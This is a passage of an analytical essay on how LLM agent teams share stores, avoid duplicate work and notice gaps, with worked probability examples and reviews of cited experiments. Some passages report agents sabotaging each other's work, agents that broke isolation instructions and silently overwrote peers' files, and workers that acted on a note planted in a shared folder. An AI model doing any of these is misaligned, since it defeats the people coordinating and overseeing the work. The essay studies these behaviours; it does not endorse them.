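A worker's context doesn't automatically update when the store changes. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for managing changes that several workers make to the same data, explains that a value a worker has read stays in its context as a fixed premise until the worker reads it again or the software notifies it of a change. In the follow-up by Abrahamsson and colleagues, every partner in the shared-store runs listed the store at step 0 and found it empty. The other partner's first write typically came at step 1, after that check.

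The chance that a worker obtains its partner's value through a listing is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{value obtained}) = P(W)\;P(L \mid W)\;P(R \mid W, L),$$

where $W$ means that the partner writes to the store, $L$ that the worker lists the entries after that write, and $R$ that it then reads the value it needs. In the original version, with the clause in place, the partner wrote for 99 of GPT-6 Astra's 100 workers with a half. All 99 listed the entries afterwards, and all 99 read the value. Without the clause, the partner wrote for only 29. Of these 29 workers, 16 had already submitted their answers and 13 were still running but never listed the store again. The middle term had fallen from 1 to 0. Two workers still got the value, by trying the name directly without a listing.

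For GPT-5.4 mini the clause had a weaker effect. The product with it was

$$\frac{50}{100}\times\frac{35}{50}\times\frac{34}{35}=0.34,$$

and without it

$$\frac{40}{100}\times\frac{11}{40}\times\frac{10}{11}=0.10.$$

The middle term again changed most. The rebuilt version showed no such effect for this model, but malformed replies had removed many of its runs. Cross-agent reads occurred in 6 of the 29 valid runs with the clause and 6 of the 39 without it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the clause made almost no difference because the partner wrote for only about one worker in ten.

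GPT-6 Astra also wrote less often without the clause, although the clause doesn't tell workers to write. The number of runs in which it wrote a half fell from 50 to 28 in the original version and to 23 in the rebuilt one. Perhaps a worker that expects to return to the store has more reason to leave something in it. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and GPT-5.4 mini wrote about as often with the clause as without it.

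With the clause, GPT-6 Astra's workers made a cross-agent read in 100% of runs in the original version, and Claude Sonnet 5's did so in 4%. Without it, both models were at 2%. The large gap comes from how the models respond to one instruction, so it would be misleading to describe GPT-6 Astra as simply the more cooperative model. Timing alone explains much less. GPT-6 Astra's rate with the clause was 50 of 50 both in the earlier runs, where workers went at their own speeds, and in the follow-up, where all four took each step together.

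The clause never mentions peers, but it partly specifies the behaviour by calling for the second look. When the clause was present, GPT-6 Astra took each of the other steps almost every time. Someone who searched the prompt for words such as "colleague" or "share" would find nothing and might conclude that the whole sequence was spontaneous.

The coordination prompt in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) is much more scripted. It tells workers to read a shared board at startup, before each new subproblem, before final integration and before submitting. If a peer already owns or has answered a question, the worker must normally choose a different one. Abrahamsson and colleagues could test the effect of telling workers to look by removing a single clause. Because this prompt also tells workers how to respond to what they read, an experimenter would need to remove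 the instructions about when to read separately from those about what to do next.

### Notes or messages

Workers wrote to shared and private stores at equal rates, as we would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves. The pattern also held without the clause, when GPT-6 Astra's workers saved a half in 28 and 23 runs with a shared store and in 27 and 20 with a private one.

But equal rates don't rule out the possibility that workers meant their entries to be read. The workers couldn't tell which kind of store they had, so one that hoped to be read would have written equally often in both. The comparison only removes a reason for believing that the entries were messages.

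Biologists who study intent in animal signals vary something the signaller can perceive. Quintero, Touitou and colleagues (2022) found in *An Audience Effect in Sooty Mangabey Alarm Calling* that wild monkeys adjust their snake alarm calls to the audience around them. The equivalent for language models would be to tell some workers that others will read the store, tell the rest that nobody will, and compare what the two groups write.

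The workers' recorded reasoning gives some further evidence for note-keeping. In the original version of the main experiment, 381 workers with a half made a cross-agent read. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched their reasoning for explicit references to another party and found them in 21 cases. Fourteen of these came from Claude Haiku 4.5, including a worker that expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". None came from GPT-6 Astra's 100 workers in this group. In 20 of the 21 cases, the reference came before the worker had seen a peer's entry, so the task's mention of a missing half probably prompted it. The researchers decided on this search only after seeing the results, and recorded reasoning may be incomplete, but nothing in it suggests that GPT-6 Astra's workers thought they were talking to anyone.

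A later experiment did vary what workers could learn about their peers. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) asked five copies of a model to predict the outputs of hidden mathematical functions. Each worker could test only a limited number of inputs on each function and was scored only on its own predictions. In one part of the experiment, the workers had access to a shared folder that their instructions did not mention. When the folder was empty, no worker tried to communicate. The researchers then planted a note from a fictitious "Agent 006", asking others to post their data so that they could look for matching functions. After that, workers running GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function.

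Other models reacted differently to the same note. GPT-6 Luna's workers wrote nothing in 30 runs, although 149 of the 150 workers saw the note. Some of Claude Fable 5.1's workers dismissed the request as irrelevant or potentially untrustworthy. Sol and Astra workers wrote more when all five workers in a run had the same functions to predict, so the likely value of a peer's data seems to have affected how much they wrote.

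The planted note both revealed a peer and asked for a reply, so the difference between its results and those from the empty folder could reflect an audience effect or just compliance with a request found in a file. Testing a note that revealed a peer but asked for nothing would separate the two explanations. The prompt also influenced the result. It told every worker to explore the entire workspace, including all subdirectories, and to read any text files before choosing an approach. This instruction didn't mention peers, but it led nearly all the workers to the note.

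The empty folder is compatible with the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, whose workers began writing to an empty store without any planted note. Their prompt offered the store as a place to save intermediate results, whereas Eichhorn and colleagues never mentioned the folder, and their workers had private space for their own files. A worker that was only keeping notes would use the store in the first experiment but would not need the folder in the second.

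### What finding a missing number can show

The tasks in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues made discovery unusually easy. Both partners' instructions contained the names C_A and C_B, so a worker that saved its half had an obvious label for it that also appeared in its partner's task. In the original version, 396 of the 615 cross-agent reads used a name that the task had supplied. The second researcher's wording also named both values. Neither version tested what happens without shared names, when one worker might save "digit_total = 39" and the other would have to guess that this was the number it needed.

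Every run also used four copies of one model. Copies may find it easier to understand each other's entries, and a habit of saving intermediate results helps most when the other workers have it too. We can't predict from these runs what would happen if a GPT-6 Astra worker shared a store with one running Gemini 3.7 Flash, which can use a saved value but almost never saves one itself.

The workers also had compatible goals, since the same final answer was correct for both partners. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three workers had to convert the same program into three different languages. They did not know about each other at first, and they began sabotaging one another's work.

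For the claims about workboards, though, the most important limit is the kind of task. A worker could not duplicate its partner's half because it didn't have the number needed to compute it. The researchers had assigned both halves, so no part of the job was left unclaimed. The store held only values, with no record of methods or how well they had worked, so there was no successful approach to copy. A worker that skips a finished row, takes on a neglected one or switches to a better source gives up something it could have kept doing. Worker 0 had no such choice, because it could not finish without the number 39.

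## Whether seeing peers' work prevents duplicate work

Seeing a peer's work can stop a worker from repeating it, but software rules and assigned tasks explain much of why workers avoid duplicate work in the systems designers report on. The best evidence that visibility helps comes from workers that saw each other's text as soon as it appeared, but their prompt also told them not to repeat one another. In longer coding jobs, workers that could see a task list still took the same tasks and overwrote each other's files.

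### The race window

In the suspension bridge example, to avoid duplicating worker 1's work, worker 2 must look at the table after worker 1 has posted a claim or a result, recognise that the entry covers the bridge it was about to research, and pick a different one. The overlap is easy to recognise if both workers refer to row 14. It is harder to recognise in a store of loose notes, where worker 1 may have written "bridge near Hull". Even if worker 2 recognises the overlap, it may still carry on, perhaps because its instructions assign it that bridge.

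Some duplicates come purely from timing. After a worker reads the board, some time passes before its own choice appears there, and any peer that looks in the meantime sees the task as open. This interval is the race window. Suppose five workers start together, read a board with 20 open tasks and each pick one at random. The chance that at least two of them pick the same task is

$$1-\frac{19\cdot 18\cdot 17\cdot 16}{20^4}\approx 0.42.$$

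Making the board easier to read would not help, because it listed no claimed tasks when the five workers looked at it. Copies of one model probably duplicate more work than this, since they tend to prefer the same tasks. If each of five copies independently has a 50% chance of taking the first task on the list, there is an 81% chance that at least two will take it.

After the workers start, they pick new tasks at different times, and the risk of duplicate work depends on how long each choice stays hidden. Suppose every task takes ten minutes and workers post only finished results. When worker 2 returns for another task, its four peers are each partway through one that still looks open. If 16 other tasks are actually open, a random pick has a 20% chance of duplicating a peer's task. Now suppose workers also post claims, which appear six seconds after they check for open tasks. Each peer then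 has only a 1% chance of holding a task that still looks open to worker 2, and the risk falls to about 0.25%. Claims therefore prevent most of these collisions even without enforcement, as long as workers read and respect them.

To ensure that two workers never take the same task, software has to pick one winner, as Linda's withdrawal operation does. CodeCRDT's claim protocol comes close, but its 50-millisecond wait before a worker confirms a claim works only if a rival's claim arrives in that time. Pugachev gives the median delay for an update as 50 milliseconds in one place and says synchronisation takes under 10 milliseconds in another. If the longer figure is right, two workers that claim a placeholder at the same moment could often both go ahead.

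### What to compare a duplicate rate with

Let $A$ be the number of items the workers complete, counting repeats, and $U$ the number of different items. The duplicate rate is

$$D = 1-\frac{U}{A}.$$

Suppose five workers each complete 20 of 100 items, so $A=100$. If each worker picks its 20 at random, the probability that no worker picks a given item is $0.8^5$. Together they cover about $100(1-0.8^5)\approx 67$ items, and the duplicate rate is 0.33.

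It is tempting to use 67 as the baseline and credit the board with anything above it. But copies of one model don't pick at random, and would probably all start with the most famous bridges. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that a copy working alone completes item $i$. If the five copies have the same preferences and choose independently, their expected coverage is

$$E[U]=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\bigl(1-(1-\pi_i)^5\bigr)\le 100(1-0.8^5).$$

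The chances $\pi_i$ add up to 20, and the sum is largest when they all equal 0.2. So 67 is the highest average that such copies can reach without seeing each other, and any shared favourites lower the average.

In a constructed example, the five workers cover 50 items with private boards, as they would if they all chose at random from the same 56. With a shared board, they cover 62. The shared board therefore added 12 items and cut the duplicate rate from 0.50 to 0.38, although it seems to have failed when compared with the random baseline. Private boards are the right baseline because they keep the workers' preferences, prompts and tools the same.

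Comparing a shared board only with the random baseline can also make a useless board look effective. If the prompt numbers the workers and each worker uses its number to choose a starting point, they might cover 90 items with private boards. If they also cover 90 with a shared board, sharing has added nothing, even though 90 is far above the random baseline of 67.

Counting completed items misses some duplicate work. GitSwarm's workers often abstained only after building and testing a solution, so their duplicated effort never produced a second completed item. A fuller measure would be the share of generated text or working time spent on items a peer had done or was doing, with deliberate checks of a peer's work counted separately.

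Duplicates also have to be counted the same way in both conditions. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) studied a related problem, code changes that work separately but break when combined. At first they ran fewer tests on the separate changes than on the combined ones, so they found clashes that did not exist. After they corrected this, only one of 834 runs on changes from a real project's history showed a clash. A duplicate count could be skewed similarly if, for example, workers with a shared board copied each other's spelling of names and workers with private boards did not. Simple matching would then miss more of the duplicates on the private boards than on the shared one.

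### Workers that see each other's text as it appears

Two systems from 2025 make the race window, the delay before one worker can see what another has started, almost as short as possible. In each, several workers run on one model and can see each other's unfinished sentences, so no worker has to post anything or decide to look. If workers still repeat each other after the first few words, they are probably failing to recognise the overlap or to change course.

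In *Group Think* (Hsu, Buffelli and colleagues, 2025), each worker, called a thinker, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on everything that all the thinkers have written so far. In one test, thinkers running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, listed items such as 100 boys' names, and the researchers counted the different items across the group. They compared the thinkers with an equal number of threads that wrote independently, which is close to a private-store control. The two arrangements did about equally well when there were few thinkers or each wrote little. With more thinkers or more text from each, the independent threads repeated items more often, and the thinkers listed more different items than the threads did.

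Hsu and colleagues attribute the slow start to the tokens that thinkers use to coordinate. But there is also little duplicate work for visibility to prevent at first. If five workers each pick four items at random from 100, about 8% of their picks are repeats, compared with 33% if each picks 20.

The prompt included instructions to consider other thinkers' output and to avoid repeats ("Make sure information that you generate is not redundant to the group"). It did not include instructions for dividing the subject, but the thinkers often divided it anyway, splitting names by region of origin, countries by continent or initial letter, and athletes by sport. In the run that Hsu and colleagues print, two thinkers both chose English names, yet the closest thing to a repeat in the excerpt is "Kaius" from one thinker and "Caius" from another. Dividing the subject fits the definition of emergent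 coordination better than avoiding repeats does, because the thinkers were not instructed to do it.

However, the prompt also gave each thinker a number and told it there were others. A thinker with that information might choose an unusual category without seeing anyone's list. Hsu and colleagues do not state whether the independent threads had the same prompt. If they did, the difference in coverage measures what visibility adds when workers are instructed to use it. Otherwise, part of the difference may come from the instruction.

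Hsu and colleagues' programming example shows that recognising an overlap is not enough to prevent duplicate work. The task was to turn students' test scores into a report, and thinkers 3 and 4 both began by claiming the calculation of average scores. Thinker 3 soon noted that thinker 4 had already started on it, and proposed to build on that work. It then wrote its own `calculate_average` function, which does the same job as thinker 4's, before moving on. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless present this run as evidence that thinkers detect redundancy and switch to something else.

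In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) used models trained to reason at length, mostly on mathematical problems. They found that a worker was often so focused on its own text that it missed a peer's solution to its problem. Every thousand tokens, their software therefore inserts "Wait, am I doing redundant work? (yes/no):" at the start of one randomly chosen worker's next paragraph. After this prompt, workers often recognised the duplication and changed their approach, though not always.

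The Hogwild! workers could already see their peer's text before the question appeared, so the question must have helped them use it. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, a clause in the prompt led workers to look at the store again. The Hogwild! question helps at a later step, when a worker has to compare what it can see with what it is doing. In both cases, the designers prompted a step that workers often missed without help.

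Rodionov and colleagues also compared pairs of workers at three levels of visibility on one set of mathematical problems. Each worker saw none of its partner's output, only finished paragraphs, or every token immediately. Another model, GPT-4o, rated how collaborative the text was from 1 to 6. Pairs with immediate visibility scored highest and pairs with none scored lowest. But the rating doesn't measure how often workers duplicated each other's work, and workers that can't see a peer can't respond to one, so a low score for them was almost inevitable.

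### Teams that choose from a visible task list

Most coding agents see their peers' work after a longer delay. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of up to five agents programming jobs with 20 parts each. They tested three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) and varied how many parts depended on earlier ones. In one experiment the researchers assigned the parts in advance, and in the other the agents chose their own. At the start of each round, every agent received a list of all 20 parts with their status and owner, then all the agents replied at the same time.

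Teams whose agents chose their own parts did worse than teams with assigned parts. Their median speed was 0.88 times that of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times, and they had a median of 19 failed tests instead of 4. Their agents wrote to the same file in the same round, replaced files that a teammate had written earlier, and attempted parts before the code they depended on was ready. Teams with assigned parts did not have these problems. The figures may overstate how well self-assigning teams did, because the researchers restarted teams that failed to finish within the limit, which happened 91 times with self-assigning teams and never with the others.

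When agents work in rounds, they can easily claim the same part, because no agent can see a claim that a peer makes in the same round. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first part, a function for formatting numbers, in round one. One planned to use two decimal places and another three. Even in the version of the job with the fewest independent parts, where five were open at the start, three agents picking at random would all choose the same part only 4% of the time. Mieczkowski and colleagues chose this run to illustrate a failure, so it can't show how common such agreement is, but we'd expect it from copies of a model with the same preferences.

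By the later rounds, the list showed who owned each part and whether it was finished, so timing cannot explain why agents replaced files in those rounds. An agent that rewrote a finished file either ignored this information or decided that the file needed repair, and the counts don't distinguish between the two.

The software locked files rather than tasks. If an agent tried to edit a file that another agent held, the software refused the edit and reported this back. By then the agent had already written its version, so the lock could prevent damage to the file but not the duplicate work.

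Agents in both experiments saw the task list, so the comparison measures the benefit of assigning tasks, not how much the list helped the self-assigning teams. Those teams might have collided far more often without it. Running a version in which each agent saw only its own claims would test this. The result shows that a visible list of owners was a poor substitute for dividing the work in advance, as Web2BigTable's orchestrator does by creating subtasks that don't overlap.

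### Locks, claims and rejected writes

Engineers who run larger teams of agents usually add some form of enforcement. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, early 2026) describes a project at Anthropic in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler over two weeks without an orchestrator. Before starting a task, an agent claimed it by creating a lock file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, in a folder called `current_tasks`. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick a different one. Carlini reports that an agent usually took the "next most obvious" problem. Without the lock files, several agents would probably have chosen the same one.

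The locks did not prevent duplicate work once the agents began to compile the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test or a different program. The kernel was one huge task, and every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 agents gave no advantage. Carlini solved this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the agents' own compiler. The random selection led different agents to different bugs, without requiring them to see any more of each other's progress.

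The locks also covered only work that an agent had declared as a task. Agents often wrote functions that already existed elsewhere in the code, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Every agent could read the existing functions in the repository, but this alone did not prevent the duplication, perhaps because a 100,000-line program is too large for an agent to search before writing each function.

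CodeCRDT lets agents see each other's work and gives them a claim protocol, but its results provide little evidence about duplication. Pugachev ran six small web-programming tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times with the work done in sequence. The table shows the change from sequential to parallel work.

| Task | Total time | Amount of code | Time per character |
|---|---|---|---|
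| Tic-tac-toe | −21.1% | −11% | −11.4% |
| Registration form | −7.1% | +10% | −15.3% |
| Markdown editor | −7.2% | −12% | +5.8% |
| Pomodoro timer | +35.9% | +82% | −25.3% |
| Dashboard | +29.1% | +98% | −34.8% |
| Algorithm visualiser | +39.4% | +189% | −51.8% |

The three tasks that slowed down are also those in which the parallel agents wrote far more code. Pugachev attributes the extra code to optimisations and safety checks, and argues that coordination was efficient because time per character fell in five of the six tasks. But if some of the extra code was duplicated, the duplication would make the agents look more productive by this measure. When he inspected 60 runs by hand, he found conflicts that included duplicate declarations. The conflict rates he reports are hard to use because the overall rate, about 5–10%, is lower than the rates for both simple tasks (20%) and complex ones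 (80%).

The design compares parallel with sequential work, so it doesn't isolate the effect of seeing peers' code. It also doesn't include a duplicate rate. To the extent that agents avoided filling the same placeholder, the claim protocol explains it, but the protocol doesn't cover possible duplication within the code they wrote.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that checks for conflicts when an agent writes. A manager first divides the job and assigns each agent a separate set of files, though agents may read others. STORM gives every file a version number and records which versions each agent has read. If any of those files has changed by the time the agent tries to write, STORM rejects the write. It then gives the agent the current content of the file, the changes to it and a list of other files that are out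 of date.

Liu and colleagues compared this with two alternatives on Commit0-Lite, an existing benchmark of 16 Python libraries with their tests but without their working code. In one, called soft isolation, only instructions kept the agents apart. In the other, each agent worked on a separate copy, and a later step merged the copies. All three arrangements used four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

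| Arrangement | Average pass rate per library (%) | Share of all tests passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.4 | 20.7 |
| Soft isolation | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Separate copies | 63.8 | 24.6 |
| STORM | 82.5 | 46.2 |

Agents under soft isolation often broke their instructions and silently overwrote each other's work, so they could evidently reach each other's files. The 17-point gap between soft isolation and STORM is therefore fairly good evidence that adding enforcement to visibility helps. The comparison is imperfect because STORM's agents also had to explain the purpose of each edit in code comments. STORM's advantage over a single agent is less consistent. With two other models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM passed a larger share of all tests than one agent did, but its average pass rate per library was lower.

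STORM also shows how enforcement and visibility can work together. When an agent's edit is rejected, the agent sees its peer's latest changes when it needs them, without having to decide to look. The rejection therefore serves the same purpose as the second look in the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues. But like the file locks in the study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, it comes after the agent has written its version, so it protects the code from outdated edits better than it prevents wasted effort. The test scores don't measure that effort.

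Dividing the work in advance did not remove all the overlap either. With up to four agents, about 22% of first-round tasks overlapped with another agent's files, and with up to eight, 35% did. The average pass rate still rose from 83% to 87%, so the benefit of adding agents can outweigh the harm from more overlap.

The software company Cursor described a similar experience with long-running coding agents in January 2026. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, checking for conflicts when an agent wrote to shared state worked better than locking that state, but the agents still needed a hierarchy to divide the tasks. This fits with the compiler project, where agents with working locks got stuck until Carlini found a way to split the kernel into separate problems.

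Xia and colleagues describe a case where information about a peer's work helps but a lock on a task would not. They gave an agent a task that used a function from Django, a web-programming library, while a script changed how that function worked. Agents that did not know about the change wrote code that failed after merging in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate message about the change fixed 89 of the 108. A lock that stops two workers from claiming the same task would not have helped, because the agent and the script had different tasks. The experiment tested incompatible rather than duplicate work, but it shows that an agent can usually adapt to a peer's change once it has the relevant facts.

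### Which reductions came from visibility

Group Think provides the strongest evidence that visibility reduces duplicate work, because its comparison threads could not see each other. The instruction to avoid redundancy caused part of the reduction, and the workers themselves mainly decided how to divide the subject. In Hogwild!, visibility allowed workers to notice duplicate work, but they often carried on with it unless the inserted question prompted them to notice.

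In CodeCRDT and the compiler project, the claim rules kept agents apart on tasks they had named. Such a rule would work even if the board showed a worker only that its claim had failed. STORM relies on assignment to prevent most overlap and on rejected writes to catch the rest. In a study by Mieczkowski and colleagues, agents with a visible list but no assignment were slower than one agent working alone.

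Locks and visibility may still both help prevent duplicate work in the same system. An agent in the compiler project might read the folder of lock files and choose a free task, or it might try to claim a taken one and have git reject the claim. Either way, the project's history would show no duplicate. An engineer could separate the two effects by logging failed claims. If five workers start together and choose at random from 20 tasks, we'd expect about one failed claim in every two such starts from timing alone. If claims kept failing at a high rate after the first round, when the lock files had been visible for minutes, the workers would be relying on the lock to prevent duplicates they could have avoided by reading the folder.

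## Whether workers notice and fill gaps that nobody was assigned

Language models can usually deal with a gap that a checklist marks, but they are much worse at noticing that something is missing from an unmarked list. They may also notice a gap and still not fill it. In the most detailed experiment, teams of coding agents were less likely than a single agent to look for faults in the finished program or to fix the ones they found. Putting one agent in charge of the whole program helped more reliably than giving all the agents a place to talk.

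### A blank row and an absent one

A worker can avoid duplicate work by checking one bridge against the table, but to find a coverage gap without a checklist it has to think of a bridge that isn't there. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes the same difference for software that checks mathematical answers. Let $C$ be the set of answers that a system proposes, and let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ is correct. Checking every proposed answer establishes

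$$\forall c \in C: P(c),$$

but a complete set of answers requires

$$\forall x: P(x) \Rightarrow x \in C.$$

Checking that each proposed answer is correct does not show whether any answers are missing. In one problem the correct answers were 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. The checker substituted 2 into the problem and accepted it, and repeating that check could not have revealed that 0 was missing.

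*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a document, such as a poem, and a copy missing about a tenth of its lines, and asked which lines were missing. Three of the models also had to find lines inserted into poems. Their F1 scores were nearly 99.5% for insertions, but 30% to 74% for deletions. When the researchers marked each missing line with a placeholder, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. Fu and colleagues suspect that a model's attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier text, has nothing to attend to where text is absent. Current models probably do better than these 2025 ones, but a worker filling a table from the web has no complete original to compare against, as the models in this test did.

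Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied a harder case, in which a model reads the transcript of a medical consultation and judges a clinical note written from it. They made pairs of notes that differed by a single error. Eight judge designs picked out the worse note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered text, but only 50% to 63% of the time (chance is 50%) when a fact was missing. When the judges saw one note at a time, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones.

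Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, one prompt of this kind flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the perfect notes. A worker could similarly list every suspension bridge it can think of before it looks at the table, but its list would also have gaps.

A worker may also add items without finding the ones that are missing. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed sets of acceptable answers. When two answers were missing from a set, the models recovered them only 10–15% of the time, yet they suggested about 1.1 additions per set even when nothing was missing. In a log, such additions could easily be mistaken for gap-filling. The weakness may be shrinking, since smaller models detected visible errors six to seven times as often as omissions, while GPT-5.1 detected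 them about 1.5 times as often. Still, no model in the study could reliably identify the specific missing answers.

A worker can correctly notice that an entry is missing and still draw the wrong conclusion. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) points out that absence from a record counts as evidence only if the record covers everything the question asks about. Models from three families often concluded too much from partial records, and changing the prompt tended to make them too cautious instead. A board that shows only finished work leaves out work in progress, so a worker that treats every blank row as neglected can duplicate what another worker is already doing.

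### What two overlapping lists reveal

Without a checklist, it is still sometimes possible to estimate how much a group has missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations by capture-recapture: they mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for two workers' lists. Say worker A finds 60 bridges and worker B finds 50, with 30 on both lists. A's list then contains 30 of B's 50 bridges, or 60%. If B's bridges are a fair sample of all the bridges there are, A must have found about 60% of the total, which gives

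$$\hat N = \frac{n_A n_B}{m} = \frac{60\cdot 50}{30} = 100,$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of shared items. Together the workers have found $60+50-30=80$ different bridges, so about 20 are missing.

The estimate assumes that B is as likely to list a bridge that A found as one that A missed. Call these two chances $p_1$ and $p_0$. If the true total is $N$, the formula gives approximately

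$$\hat N \approx n_A + (N-n_A)\,\frac{p_0}{p_1}.$$

This equals $N$ only if the two chances are the same, and they probably differ once B can read A's list. In each row of this constructed example, there are 100 bridges and the workers have found 80 of them.

| What B does | Length of B's list | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees A's list | 50 | 30 | 100 | 20 |
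| Leaves out 20 bridges because A has them | 30 | 10 | 180 | 100 |
| Copies the 30 bridges it lacked from A | 80 | 60 | 80 | 0 |

If B avoids every bridge on A's list, the overlap is zero and the formula gives no answer. So as workers get better at avoiding duplicates, their lists become less useful for estimating what they have both missed.

Keeping the lists private removes this problem but not the one caused by using two copies of the same model. If each copy has a 90% chance of finding each of 50 famous bridges and a 10% chance of finding each of 50 obscure ones, each copy finds 50 bridges on average, and the two share about 41. The formula then estimates a total of 61. The copies have found 59 between them, so only two seem to be missing, but 41 are. Workers running different models might have less of this overlap. On a benchmark such as WideSearch, a researcher can count the missing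 rows against the correct table.

### Agents that choose a role after seeing earlier work

Many jobs don't divide into an obvious list of parts, so agents have to judge for themselves what is still missing. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, Dochkina (2026) gave groups of agents invented problems of this kind, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. The experiment included more than 25,000 task runs, with eight models, 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols, or ways of organising the group. Dochkina gives detailed results for four of the protocols. The scores below come from a pilot with eight agents running GPT-4.1 mini. A separate model rated each solution for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness, on a scale from 0.25 to 1.

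| Protocol | What an agent has to go on | When agents decide | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The finished output of every earlier agent | One after another | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | A role that one agent assigns to it | After the assignment, in parallel | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | All at once, after announcing intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | A record of roles from previous tasks | All at once | 0.503 |

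With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, the Sequential protocol scored 0.875 and the Coordinator protocol 0.767. The difference was similar with two other models, at about 12%.

Dochkina plausibly attributes the advantage to agents seeing completed work, but the comparison changes several things at once. Agents in the Sequential protocol also take turns, which eliminates the race window. No reported protocol has agents take turns without seeing earlier outputs, so the results can't show how much the fixed order contributes by itself. Broadcast comes closest to isolating visibility, since its agents all decide at the same time, as in Shared, but can see one another's intentions. It scored almost the same as Shared. That might be because intentions are less useful than finished work, or because agents that read the same announcements at the same time all react the same way.

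Letting agents choose their own roles seems to contribute less than the headline result suggests. In a separate comparison with eight agents, free choice raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 0.574 to 0.594 but lowered GLM-5's from 0.574 to 0.519. Dochkina counts 5,006 different role names among groups of eight agents. This count doesn't measure how many different contributions the agents made, because an agent that calls itself a "migration risk analyst" may repeat what an earlier "security planner" wrote.

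The Sequential protocol lets agents abstain. In one representative experiment, 60 agents did not contribute. Dochkina's text says that 38 of them (63%) withdrew by their own decision, but the figure caption gives 38%. Either way, an agent that abstains because others have covered the subject is avoiding redundant work, which is different from finding work that others have missed. Abstaining can even create gaps, as Dochkina reports that less capable models abstained too often and left parts of the task undone.

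The paper does not print its prompts, so how far they shaped these choices is unknown. A capable model could produce the same output whether it was told to "choose a role" or to "choose a role that covers what your predecessors left out", but only the first prompt would leave the agents to notice the gaps on their own. One of the four protocols without detailed results is called Stigmergic, and judging by its name, it should be the closest to workers sharing a store.

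Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, offer a better example of agents taking on a job no one assigned. They put three agents with minimal prompts in charge of a shared text store that steadily decayed. The agents remembered nothing between turns except what they could read. They developed ways of maintaining the store and divided up roles. But decay in an agent's only memory is hard to overlook, whereas a missing bridge causes no such trouble for the workers that fail to notice it.

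### Twelve mathematicians in one conversation

Some reports of a spontaneous division of labour involve no separate workers. In *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence*, Maltsev (2025) prompted DeepSeek R1 to simulate a conference of 12 mathematicians with different specialities. The model had failed when asked directly to prove that a certain algebraic group has only one element, but the simulated conference produced a correct proof after three rounds of review. "Mathematician 8", a specialist in commutators, caught a serious error about a related operation, "Mathematician 10" confirmed it and "Mathematician 6" repaired it. Maltsev concludes that division of labour "emerged without pre-assignment".

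One model wrote all 12 characters in one conversation. It had every speciality in its context and produced both the error and the name of the character who would find it. No participant had to look at another's work or work out what the others had left undone, so the conversation does not show a division of labour. The prompts also asked for much of what happened. They told the model to keep each mathematician in character, and later to have all of them speak "one by one" and point out weak spots. Maltsev, acting as chair, then asked for repairs.

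The statistical evidence consists of two errors, each caught by a character with a matching speciality. Maltsev assumes that two of the 12 characters would match each error, so the probability of both matches occurring by chance is $(2/12)^2\approx 0.028$. If three would match, the probability is 0.063, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The matches are also open to interpretation. Maltsev credits "Mathematician 12" with noticing a misused term because of a background in algorithmic methods, but the prompt described that character as an expert in the consequences of relations.

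The conference solved a problem that the direct prompt had not, but it also used far more text, a human moderator and repeated requests to check for errors. Any of these might have helped a single unnamed reasoner just as much.

### Problems that belong to nobody

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of separate agents with a single agent doing the whole job. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight modules. All the agents could read the shared workspace, but in the basic arrangement they could not message each other.

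In the main task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions set two goals: catch at least 95% of cases, and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 27 of them would cost at least $1,445 per patient. An agent that ran the finished program on real records could see how many patients with sepsis it would discharge untreated. But a coder could complete its own module without running the whole program, and no particular agent would be responsible for the missing test.

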